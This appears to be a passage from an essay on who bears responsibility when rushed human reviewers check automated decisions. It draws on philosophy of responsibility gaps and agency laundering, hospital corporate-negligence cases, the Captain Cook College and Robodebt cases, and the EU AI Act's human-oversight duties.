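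The hospital may also say that if it did not offer fast, cheap readings, another hospital would. Thompson rejects this excuse for individuals because, if it cleared one person, it would clear all the others too, and nobody would be responsible for something they all did. The same reasoning applies to competing hospitals. Still, competition can reduce the blame on any one of them, and it is a reason to set a common minimum standard for all.

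### Responsibility gaps

Matthias is concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. Nobody can predict exactly what such a machine will do, so nobody has enough control to take responsibility for it. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for the resulting cases, in which the usual ways of assigning responsibility conflict with our sense of justice.

In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, he considers having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this "the trivial solution" and dismisses it because the software is meant for places without experts. If an expert were available for every machine, he says, nobody would need the machine. Many organisations have since adopted a version of this solution in which an expert takes responsibility for every output but has time to verify only a few.

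Matthias also says that human supervision is sometimes impossible "in principle or for economic reasons". These two reasons should not count equally, because no person can control sixteen lifts in real time, but a hospital can choose whether to hire another doctor. Although the hospital could not predict which scans the software would misread on the fast day, it could predict that a doctor with 2.4 minutes would miss more of the mistakes.

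Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of gap in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. In a culpability gap, people cause harm but all have legitimate excuses. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software gave his scan a low score. In a public accountability gap, public bodies cannot explain themselves to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor keeps its methods secret. An active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong, when people do not realise that preventing harm is their job, or know it but lack the training, the motivation or the strength to resist pressure from superiors.

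They add that complex bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning. There is probably no culpability gap on the fast day, because the hospital could foresee the extra errors. But there may well be an active responsibility gap, if the head of department thinks that the doctor is responsible for safety and the doctor thinks that he is responsible for her workload.

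Other philosophers, including Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think that such gaps need not trouble us. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable for AI. This objection is strong for the inner workings of a learning system. It is weaker for a doctor's workload, because radiologists knew roughly how long it takes to read a scan before they had software to help.

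### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that such control requires more than a person's presence in the process, and they propose two necessary conditions.

The first, tracking, requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts. One image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. On the fast day, the doctor would have signed the same report whether or not the patient had a tumour, so for that patient the system failed to track the fact that mattered.

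The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person who designed, deployed or used the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her answerable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

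The clinic with the default setting fits this description closely. The developer knows that low-scoring findings can be early tumours and assumes that clinics will adjust the setting. The clinic's doctors accept that they are responsible for diagnoses but believe that the software shows them everything important. The doctors had a duty to check, but designers have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult, and this setting hides the very findings that would show doctors it is a bad one. Most of the blame belongs with the developer if it put the warning on page 212 of the manual, but much of it moves to the clinic if the software explained the risk and asked the clinic to choose a threshold on the first day. The large hospital chose the same setting after its own tests, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that the risk was hidden.

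Someone can have meaningful control in this sense and still act wrongly. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is therefore culpable. An insurer that set a fast pace because it wanted more refusals would be culpable for the same reason.

### Agency laundering and accountability sinks

After the harm, an organisation can add a separate wrong by hiding its part in the decision. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham compare this with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with legitimate income. An agent launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

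1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It gives another process, person or body a causal part in them.
3. It presents that other party as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
4. It thereby obscures its own causal part.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happens.

Their simplest example involves no technology. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering its supporters, so she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows will abolish it. She then tells the objectors that the committee decided. If she had set up the same committee because she really was committed to democracy, this would not have been laundering, even if the committee had made the same decision.

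One of Rubel and colleagues' real cases is Houston's school district, which used a company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. In the scheme's first three years, between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective left. The district said it would not correct an individual teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. It defended the formula as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues answer that pupils' progress differs from a teacher's contribution to it, so the district had no good grounds for telling teachers they were ineffective.

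An organisation can launder its agency through a human reviewer as well as through software. If the hospital answers a complaint about the fast day by saying that "a specialist checked every scan", it presents the doctor as a reliable safeguard and leaves out the 2.4 minutes it gave her. An organisation can also launder its agency by appealing to a responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues imagine a toy company that sells a learning robot without testing it properly. When the robot injures a child, the company says that nobody could have predicted what it would learn.

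An accountability sink can exist without anyone misleading anyone else. The economist Dan Davies introduced the term in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In a Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he defines it as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". *Accountability sinks*, by 250bpm, gives the example of a couple who quarrel about the dishes and agree to take alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it is not their turn.

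Davies adds, in a passage from his book quoted in Working Library's *The Unaccountability Machine*, that a sink has to break the link between the affected person's response and how the system operates. The invented insurer does this by not counting the refusals that patients overturn on appeal, so a patient can win his own case without anyone reconsidering the target or the summary. Sinks and laundering also need different remedies. An insurer that launders its agency owes patients an honest account, while one with a sink needs to send the results of appeals to somebody who can change the nurses' conditions.

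### The same cases under each idea

| Idea | The fast day | The refused request | The careless doctor | The default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Whoever set the list shares responsibility with the doctor | The head of department is easy to identify | Hardly arises | Developer and clinic each did part |
| Responsibility gap | No gap in blame, because the hospital could foresee more errors | None, because the letter proves knowledge | None | Possible, if neither party could have known enough |
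| Meaningful human control | Missing for the doctor; responsibility traces to the hospital | The same, with less blame for the doctor | The doctor had it and did not use it | Missing, if each party relied on the other |
| Agency laundering | Occurs if the hospital cites the doctor's check and hides the pace | Worse if it also hides her letter | None, if the hospital describes her conditions truthfully | Occurs if the developer blames "the clinic's settings" |
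| Accountability sink | Exists if missed tumours never lead to a review of the pace | Exists if patients' complaints are as futile as her letter | Unlikely, if someone investigates | Exists if the developer never learns of missed tumours |

The careless doctor's case is the only one in which the reviewer is mainly responsible under all five ideas. Her hospital gave her what she needed, so the five-step argument does not apply to the hospital unless it knew about her habit and did nothing.

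None of the five ideas can replace the argument about feasible alternatives. A hospital might tell its patients, "Our doctors have 2.4 minutes per scan. We know that they miss more tumours at this pace, and we chose it to save money." This hospital would have laundered nothing, its managers would understand the system and accept that they are answerable, and anyone could find the person who made the decision. It would still be to blame for the extra tumours its doctors miss, because it could have given them more time.

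## How courts find fault in the organisation itself

A hospital can be to blame for its doctors' workload and still win in court, because patients who sue must fit their complaint into a recognised legal claim. They can claim vicarious liability, in which an employer pays for an employee's wrong, or direct liability, in which they must prove that the organisation broke a duty of its own.

### When the employee did nothing wrong

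Vicarious liability works well against the hospital whose doctor watched football instead of reading scans, because she was careless at work and her employer must pay for that, but it works badly against the invented insurer, whose nurse had three minutes and a half-page summary for each patient. If a court takes those conditions into account, it may find that no reasonable nurse would have done better, in which case she did nothing wrong and the insurer is not vicariously liable. If the court ignores the conditions, it will find her negligent for not opening the record. The insurer then pays, but the court has placed the fault on her. Either way, the court can decide the case without asking who set the pace at fifteen cases an hour.

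Lawyers often use "vicarious" loosely to cover three different ideas. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), the Australian law professor Elise Bant follows two High Court judges in distinguishing them. A company can be liable because the law treats someone else's act as its own, for example when it authorised the act. It can be liable for another person's wrong, which is vicarious liability in the strict sense. Or it can owe a "non-delegable" duty, which it cannot discharge by giving the job to someone else, however competent.

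### A safe system of work

Among these direct duties, the oldest one about working conditions is the employer's duty to its own workers. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1937), a Scottish miner was leaving the pit at the end of his shift when the haulage machinery started and crushed him. The company argued that it had left the running of the mine to a qualified manager. At the time, a worker could not make his employer pay for a fellow worker's negligence, so this argument would have defeated his claim. The House of Lords rejected it and held that an employer personally owes its workers competent colleagues, adequate equipment and a proper system of work with effective supervision.

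A system of work can be unsafe because it gives people too much work. John Walker managed social workers for Northumberland County Council, had a breakdown under a growing load of child-abuse cases, and returned after being promised extra help. The council withdrew the help and he broke down again. In 1994 the High Court in London held the council liable for the second breakdown but not the first, which it could not reasonably have foreseen.

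The insurer's nurse could rely on this duty if the hourly target made her ill, but the patient who fell at home could not, because the employer owes the duty to its workers. New South Wales has since passed a statute containing a version of the duty for digital work systems.

English courts have applied similar reasoning to patients' claims. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (Court of Appeal, 1989), more than an hour passed between the births of twins because no senior doctor came, and the second twin suffered brain damage. The hospital worked on two sites and had to call doctors from one to the other. Either the system for calling them was inadequate or somebody had operated it carelessly, and the authority could not show otherwise, so the family did not need to identify a careless employee.

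### Corporate negligence in American hospitals

American courts went further. In 1960 Dorrence Darling, an 18-year-old college football player, broke his leg, and the doctor on emergency duty at a hospital in Charleston, Illinois, put it in plaster. Darling's toes swelled, darkened and went cold. After two weeks he moved to another hospital, where surgeons eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee. The doctor settled, but the Charleston hospital said that it only provided the premises and that medical decisions belonged to doctors.

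In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital. The jury could have found that the hospital had too few trained nurses to recognise and report a patient's failing circulation, or that it should have required a second doctor to examine him. The court also let the jury consider the hospital's own bylaws and its accrediting body's standards as evidence of what it should have done. Courts could similarly treat an organisation's written promises about human review as evidence against it.

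The Pennsylvania Supreme Court set out the doctrine more fully in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991). Linda Thompson was taking blood-thinning medicine when the hospital admitted her after a car accident, and she then suffered bleeding in the brain and partial paralysis. The court allowed her claim to go to trial and listed four duties that a hospital owes its patients directly. The table applies them to the hospital that gives a doctor 200 scans a day to check with software.

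| Duty in *Thompson* | What it could require of the hospital |
|---|---|
| Keep facilities and equipment safe and adequate | Test the software on its own patients and change settings that hide tumours |
| Select and retain competent doctors | Appoint people who can read a scan without the software |
| Oversee everyone who practises medicine there | Re-read a sample of the scans that doctors have signed |
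| Adopt and enforce rules that ensure good care | Limit the number of scans on a day's list |

Under *Thompson*, the patient must show that the hospital knew, or should have known, of the defect or procedure that harmed her, and that the hospital's failure was a substantial cause of the harm. She need not prove that any doctor was negligent. The hospital's knowledge would have been easy to prove in the case of the head of department who refused his doctor's written request for fewer scans. Causation raises the problem of averages again. A patient may struggle to prove it if, even with more time, the doctor would have had only a one-in-three chance of finding her tumour.

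The doctrine can also apply to insurers, at least when they give medical advice. In *Shannon v. McNulty* (1998), a Pennsylvania appeal court allowed a corporate negligence claim against a health plan whose telephone nurses had advised a woman in premature labour. Her son died two days after birth. If an insurer only refuses to pay, and the patient has cover through an employer, federal benefits law usually displaces state negligence claims, as the US Supreme Court held in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004).

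### What AI does to negligence

Andrew Selbst's "Negligence and AI's Human Users" (2020) explains why claims against individual users are likely to fail more often as they rely on AI. He identifies four difficulties:

- A user often cannot foresee how the system will fail, because the model relies on statistical patterns that do not resemble human reasoning.
- People have limited attention and skill, so a duty to watch the system constantly may demand something nobody can do.
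- Software brings security flaws into decisions that did not previously depend on software. An attacker might alter a scan in a way that no doctor could see.
- A tool that is reasonable to use on average may concentrate its errors on one group, whose members then bear the losses.

Suing the organisation eases the first two difficulties. A doctor cannot foresee which of today's scans the software will misread, but a hospital with 10,000 past readings can measure how often the software misreads scans and for which patients. The hospital can also plan for the limits of its doctors' attention, which have been known for decades. The other two remain. A hospital may be no better than its doctors at detecting a skilled attack, and a court may accept a tool that reduces total errors even if it increases errors for a minority.

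### Reading a company's mind from its routines

Fraud and most serious crimes, unlike negligence, require a guilty state of mind. A company has no mind, so courts have traditionally looked for a person whose state of mind can count as the company's. In England this has meant someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop charged the full price for washing powder that Tesco had advertised at a discount, because the shop's manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that a shop manager was too junior to count as the company, so Tesco escaped conviction.

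Bant, in *Catching the corporate conscience*, objects that this rule works for small firms, where one person knows everything, but fails for large ones, which spread knowledge among many employees or automate the work altogether. She proposes "systems intentionality" instead. On her account, a company carries out its purposes through systems of conduct, meaning its coordinated procedures, policies and habits, and these systems both reveal and embody its intentions. A court can therefore assess the system without first finding a guilty employee.

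She compares this with watching a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to make a cake and must know what flour is. If pancakes come out every time and the cook keeps serving them to customers, the cook cannot credibly claim for long that they are a mistake.

Several Australian financial firms charged customers for services they did not provide, including taking life-insurance payments from people who had died. Executives said they had not known and blamed outdated computers. Bant argues in *Rethinking Public Responsibility* that a firm selling life insurance knows its customers will die. If it sets up deductions that continue until someone stops them, and gives nobody that job, it has chosen to keep taking the money. She accepts that real mistakes happen, such as a programmer's slip, but would make the company prove them. The excuse also becomes weaker the longer a company keeps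 a system running after complaints arrive.

### Captain Cook College removes two checks

Australia's highest court, the High Court, considered this model in a case about student loans. Productivity Partners, trading as Captain Cook College, sold online diplomas that cost up to about A$20,000. The federal government paid the fees, and students owed it the fee plus 20 per cent, repayable once their income passed a threshold. A student incurred the debt if she was still enrolled on the "census date", about two weeks after a unit of study began. By August 2015, sales agents recruited more than 90 per cent of the college's students, and they earned 20 per cent of the fee for each student still enrolled on that date.

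Agents therefore had a reason to sign up people who did not understand the debt or could not do the course. Until September 2015 the college had two checks against this. About 48 hours after an application, when the agent was no longer present, staff phoned the applicant to make sure she understood the cost and could do the work. They also monitored new students in their first weeks, and withdrew those who did not take part and could not be reached before the census date.

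According to the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the college knew what these checks prevented. It had recorded complaints about its agents. In late 2014 its managers discussed an audit of a partner campus that did not withdraw inactive students. About 85 per cent of those who passed the census date there had never logged in. The college's figures from May 2015 showed that about half its recruits left before the first census date, largely because staff withdrew them.

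Agents complained that enrolment was "convoluted and difficult" and took their recruits elsewhere. With revenue falling, the college changed both checks on 7 September 2015. Agents could now start the telephone call and sit beside the applicant during it, and staff stopped withdrawing people they could not reach. Three weeks earlier, the corporate services manager had urged the chief executive to keep both the rigorous calls and the withdrawals.

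| | November 2014 to 6 September 2015 | 7 September to 18 December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of these with no log-in to the course | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of these with no unit of competency completed | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Fees the college claimed and kept | A$7.4 million | A$54.2 million |

About 225 enrolments in the first period left students with a debt for a course they never opened, compared with about 5,200 in the much shorter second period. The old checks were far from perfect, since four-fifths of the students who got past them finished nothing. But the trial judge found that removing the checks was a substantial cause of the change.

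Australia's consumer regulator sued a college under a law that bans "unconscionable" business conduct and expressly covers a "system of conduct". The college replied that it had never intended its agents to mislead anyone, and that a system could be imperfect without being unconscionable. All seven judges ruled against the college.

They also upheld a finding against Blake Wills, chief operating officer of the college's parent company. He had attended the meetings about the audit and chaired the one at which managers came to expect the changes. According to the High Court of Australia's short official summary, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission & Ors* (2024), he was liable because he knew the essential facts and took part in the conduct. He did not have to know that a court would call it unconscionable.

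### How far the judges went

Justice Michelle Gordon adopted Bant's model most fully. She wrote that "corporations 'think' and act through systems", and inferred from the removal of the checks that the college intended the result. Justice Simon Steward agreed with her reasons for finding the conduct unconscionable. Justice Robert Beech-Jones endorsed the part of her judgment that includes her account of systems, but relied on the reasons of Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot to reject the college's appeal. Gageler and Jagot said the college's argument about intention rested on an incomplete account of the facts.

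Justice James Edelman reached a similar position through what he called "systems liability", which is narrower in two respects. First, he requires a system that someone built with the authority of the people who control the company, whereas Gordon accepts that a system may develop as a practice. If a middle manager at the insurer had invented the hourly target without approval, Gordon's version would more easily treat it as the insurer's own. Second, Edelman distinguishes foreseeing a result from intending it. A company intends a result if it chooses that result as a goal or as a means to one. He accepted that enrolling misled students was not the college's goal, but held that it was the college's means of raising profit.

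Four of the seven judges supported the model to differing degrees, so the decision is an important precedent but does not yet establish a general rule. Bant calls the endorsement "necessarily partial and constrained" because the court had to deal only with the issues in front of it. The case also did not test the model where it would matter most, since the chief executive and Wills both knew about the risks and the older method of finding a guilty individual would probably have worked. Justice Jacqueline Gleeson described the regulator's case as one about what the college's "directing mind or minds" knew or should have known.

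Lawyers can already use the judgment to decide what evidence to look for. Gordon listed staff testimony, internal scripts, pay and promotion criteria, complaint procedures, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. The invented insurer's appraisal formula, one-click acceptance and uncounted appeals would all belong on that list. In the *Lokken* case, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence of the same kind, its records on staff evaluation and pay.

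That evidence would not settle whether the insurer acted intentionally. If it had once let its nurses review four cases an hour, found that they overturned many refusals, and raised the target to fifteen to stop them, it would resemble the college. If it had picked fifteen because a manager thought it sounded efficient, and never measured the effect, it would look careless. Bant replies that the insurer would find it harder to plead carelessness with each month it kept the target while patients won their appeals.

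### The English contrast, and some doubts

English law still starts with the guilt of individuals. In 2023 Parliament added senior managers to the people whose guilt counts as the company's, at first for economic crimes, but a prosecutor relying on that rule must still prove that a manager was guilty. The Law Commission of England and Wales examined Bant's model in 2022 but left it out of the main options for reform it gave the government.

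Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, argues that English judges have begun to reason about systems without using the term. His examples are cases in which people harmed by a subsidiary sued its parent company. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the parent had to compensate a subsidiary's worker for a disease caused by asbestos, because it knew more about the danger than the subsidiary did and was involved in the subsidiary's health and safety policy. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to pursue a claim over pollution from a mine, partly because the parent had published environmental standards for the whole group and said it enforced them.

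These cases support his argument only up to a point, because they are negligence cases. The claimant need not prove what the company intended, so the court can focus on the company's system. For most harm that comes from rushed review, this may be enough. An injured patient needs compensation and the hospital needs a reason to change, and proving that the hospital breached a duty can achieve both. Intention matters more for penalties, for damages meant to punish, and for saying publicly that an organisation did something worse than make a mistake.

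One difficulty with systems intentionality is that the answer depends on how the system is described. The insurer's system could be described as one for having nurses review refusals or, at a different level of detail, as one for issuing refusals with nurses' names on them. Bant says that a court must choose the right level of generality, and that what happens in practice counts for more than written policy. That helps, but two judges who agreed on every fact could still choose different levels. Hindsight is also a danger, because a harmful result makes almost any design look deliberate. The college's case largely avoided that danger because the managers had seen the audit of the partner campus before they removed the checks.

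### Robodebt

Bant has also applied her model to a government. In 2015 Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, began claiming back supposed overpayments through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on it in July 2023.

The law based welfare payments on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often a year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

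Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which Centrelink pays correctly. In this simplified example, she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. At that income, her benefit would have been A$450 lower each fortnight, so the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same every fortnight, but people with steady jobs seldom need welfare.

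Accounts differ on how much staff checked, partly because the process changed. Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated mismatches between tax and welfare records, often by obtaining payslips from employers, though they sometimes averaged income too. In the first stage of the scheme, staff still handled the cases but could use averaged income if the person did not supply better evidence. From mid-2016 an online system could write to a person, average her income if she did not reply, and raise a debt without an officer examining her case. After a public outcry the department gave staff a larger role again, but they could still fall back on averaging. These later reviewers could do little to prevent false debts, because the method they had to apply produced them.

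The scheme shifted much of the checking to the people accused of owing money. Bant points out that they had to find pay records, often years old, that nobody had told them to keep. They could be penalised for not engaging with Centrelink, even if they had left welfare and moved house. The government also removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts and took money from people's tax refunds.

Officials had warnings from the start. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services that the process was creating false debts. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled repeatedly that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal published only appeal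 decisions, other claimants did not learn of his rulings. In 2018 an outside law firm gave advice similar to that of the 2014 lawyers, which the department left in draft.

Savings targets help explain why the scheme continued. The government had counted the expected recoveries in its budget, and Holmes concluded that officials failed to pass on legal advice because ministers were pressing them to deliver those savings. She also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. He rejected her findings.

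The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that a debt based on them was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, and recorded that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money and added A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after claimants used evidence from the royal commission to reopen the case. The payments could not repair all the harm. The commission also recorded depression and suicide among the people pursued under the scheme.

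Few officials have faced consequences. An inquiry by the public service commissioner found that 12 people had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it penalised only four. The former heads of the departments were not sanctioned because they no longer held those posts. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

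### Did the government intend it?

Murphy called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but said that proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful was "quite another thing". At the royal commission, ministers blamed their departments, and senior officials said they had not understood the system.

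Bant argues that these answers matter much less when the question is about the government as a whole. The government ran an automatic scheme that averaged income, and aimed it at people whose incomes were by definition insecure. Those features were certain to produce false debts, and anyone operating the scheme had to know that. Every later obstacle, from the old payslips to the unpublished rulings, made the debts harder to challenge. She concludes that the scheme's real purpose was to raise money, and that it was at least reckless and arguably predatory, because it could raise the expected sums only if many people could not defend themselves.

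Her case for recklessness is strong. She defines it as going ahead unreasonably in the face of a known risk, and after Carney's rulings the government had heard about the risk from its own tribunal. Her case for a predatory purpose depends on a question of fact that can't be settled from the scheme's design alone. By Edelman's test, the government intended the false debts only if they were a means to its savings. They were a means if the budget depended on them, but may have been a side effect that officials ignored if true overpayments alone could have met the budget. The forecasts and the assumptions behind them would be better evidence on this than the design.

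Bant presents her argument as a thought experiment, since the consumer law used against the college applies to trade and commerce. Her argument could still affect claims against governments. The tort of misfeasance in public office, which covers deliberate or reckless abuse of public power, normally requires a guilty individual official, and most such claims fail. If courts accepted her model, claimants could bring the claim against the government itself.

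### When officials let the software decide

People can also challenge a public body's decision without proving that anyone had a guilty mind. An official with a statutory discretion must not "fetter" it by following a policy so rigidly that she ignores the case in front of her, or hand the decision to someone the statute does not authorise. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the English minister responsible for planning refused to let a company dig gravel on good farmland. His policy was to refuse such requests unless the minister of agriculture withdrew his objection. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the minister of agriculture decide.

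An official who accepts every recommendation from a program may be doing what that minister did. "Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" (2019), by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, examines this kind of unthinking reliance. Such reliance can be unlawful as well as unwise, because the official has either bound herself to the program's output or handed her decision to the software. The organisation can be the cause. For example, a department that demands written reasons for rejecting a recommendation, but none for accepting it, pushes its officials towards fettering their discretion.

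These rules have limits. An official may consult software and often agree with it, so long as she remains willing to depart from it. Legislation can authorise automated decisions, as Australian social security law does. The rules also concern discretion, so they do not cover Robodebt's central error. Whether someone owed money was a question of fact, and averaging their income did not prove the debt. The usual remedy is an order to decide again, which helps a person whose benefit was stopped but does not compensate her for the months without it. The rules also do not bind a private insurer in its ordinary business.

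Requiring human thought for a decision to exist can harm the people the requirement should protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax officer used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to say a man could settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum. He paid it, but the tax office then demanded more interest, and two of three judges sided with the office. They held that nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so there was no decision for him to rely on.

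## Statutes that put duties on developers, deployers and employers

A patient who sues over a rushed refusal has usually been harmed already, and must fit his complaint into rules that judges developed for other disputes. Legislatures can act earlier by regulating the conditions in which people review decisions. The EU has done so in its AI Act and Platform Work Directive, as has New South Wales, Australia, in a 2026 statute on digital work systems. As of early December 2026, few of the organisations these laws target had to comply yet.

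### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring or decisions about public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products such as lifts, or are themselves regulated products such as medical devices.

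The list includes software that assesses risks or sets prices for health insurance, and software that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. A private insurer's tool for approving treatments doesn't clearly fit either description. The invented insurer might therefore owe no high-risk duties if it moved to Europe, though a public insurer with the same model and nurse probably would owe them.

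A developer can also take a listed system out of the high-risk category by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks work a person has already finished. No authority reviews this conclusion before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a tool meant only to support them.

### What developers and deployers owe under the AI Act

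Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Developers can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to take. A public insurer's nurse would therefore be entitled to a working override and a description of the model's known weaknesses. A summary that omits physiotherapists' notes without warning would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. But Article 14 contains nothing about how many cases she must decide.

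The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the Act's duties for deployers in full. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

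Article 26 does not mention time or workload either. A regulator could argue that a reviewer who cannot open the records lacks the "necessary support". The insurer would cite the article's third paragraph, which preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities". The regulator would have the better argument, though a court might not agree. That freedom exists so that the deployer can carry out oversight, and a nurse who reads one record in fifteen is barely doing so.

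Incentives get even less attention. Article 26 requires the insurer to give its nurse authority to override the model, but it does not forbid the insurer from lowering her performance rating for using that authority, and it does not protect her from dismissal.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of these duties. They can fine a developer or deployer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Patients can complain to the authority, but the Act itself gives them no right to claim compensation.

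### Why awareness is hard to enforce

The Act names automation bias only in the developer's article, although the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this to EU product-safety law, which focuses on whoever makes a product. They argue that the division of duties does not match the causes of the bias, since the deployer sets the workload and chooses and trains the reviewers. They propose reading the two articles together, so that the training and support a deployer must provide would include making reviewers aware of the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. They consider this reading plausible, but no court has tested it because the duties do not apply yet.

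Awareness is also a state of mind, so it is hard for a regulator to check. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a developer should not be able to fulfil the duty just by adding a warning about automation bias to its manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But an authority would still have to prove that the warning had failed. A single wrong decision seldom proves bias, since careful reviewers make mistakes too, and recreating a workplace as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

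They expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions of review, including what reviewers were told and the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps could be strong evidence that a reviewer was too hurried to look. But the Act requires deployers to keep only the logs that the system generates automatically, and these need not record how long the nurse had each file open.

The parties may disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose developer treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Suppose an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result fails the developer's test. The reviewer may still consider it fair because the numbers are so small, and a court applying discrimination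 law might use neither standard. So nobody can say with confidence that the reviewer was biased when she accepted the list.

Their reading of Article 14 also has a weakness, because it would make a developer answerable for whether the nurse is actually aware of the bias, though the developer has no control over her hourly target. And awareness may not help enough, since in Skitka's experiment teaching students about the bias did not reduce the number of events they missed. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves criticise the Act for addressing only awareness, because a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

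They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research, which developers, and ideally deployers, would have to follow. Testing each oversight arrangement for bias might be the best method, but they doubt legislators will require anything so costly for every system. They also warn that developers might protect themselves by encouraging reviewers to distrust the software, to the detriment of the deployer and the people affected.

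### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026 to postpone its high-risk duties. The duties for listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to prove compliance before the standards were finished. The proposed changes to the GDPR are separate and still under negotiation.

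The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it may narrow Article 14 in practice. The Commission can now limit that article for AI in regulated products if other EU safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must now also issue guidelines on Article 26, and these could settle whether "support" includes enough time.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer, because the high-risk rules cover a system on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2026 could therefore use it for years without having any Article 26 duties. Halving the time its staff have for each applicant would probably not trigger those duties, because the software's design would stay the same. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even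 if the design doesn't change.

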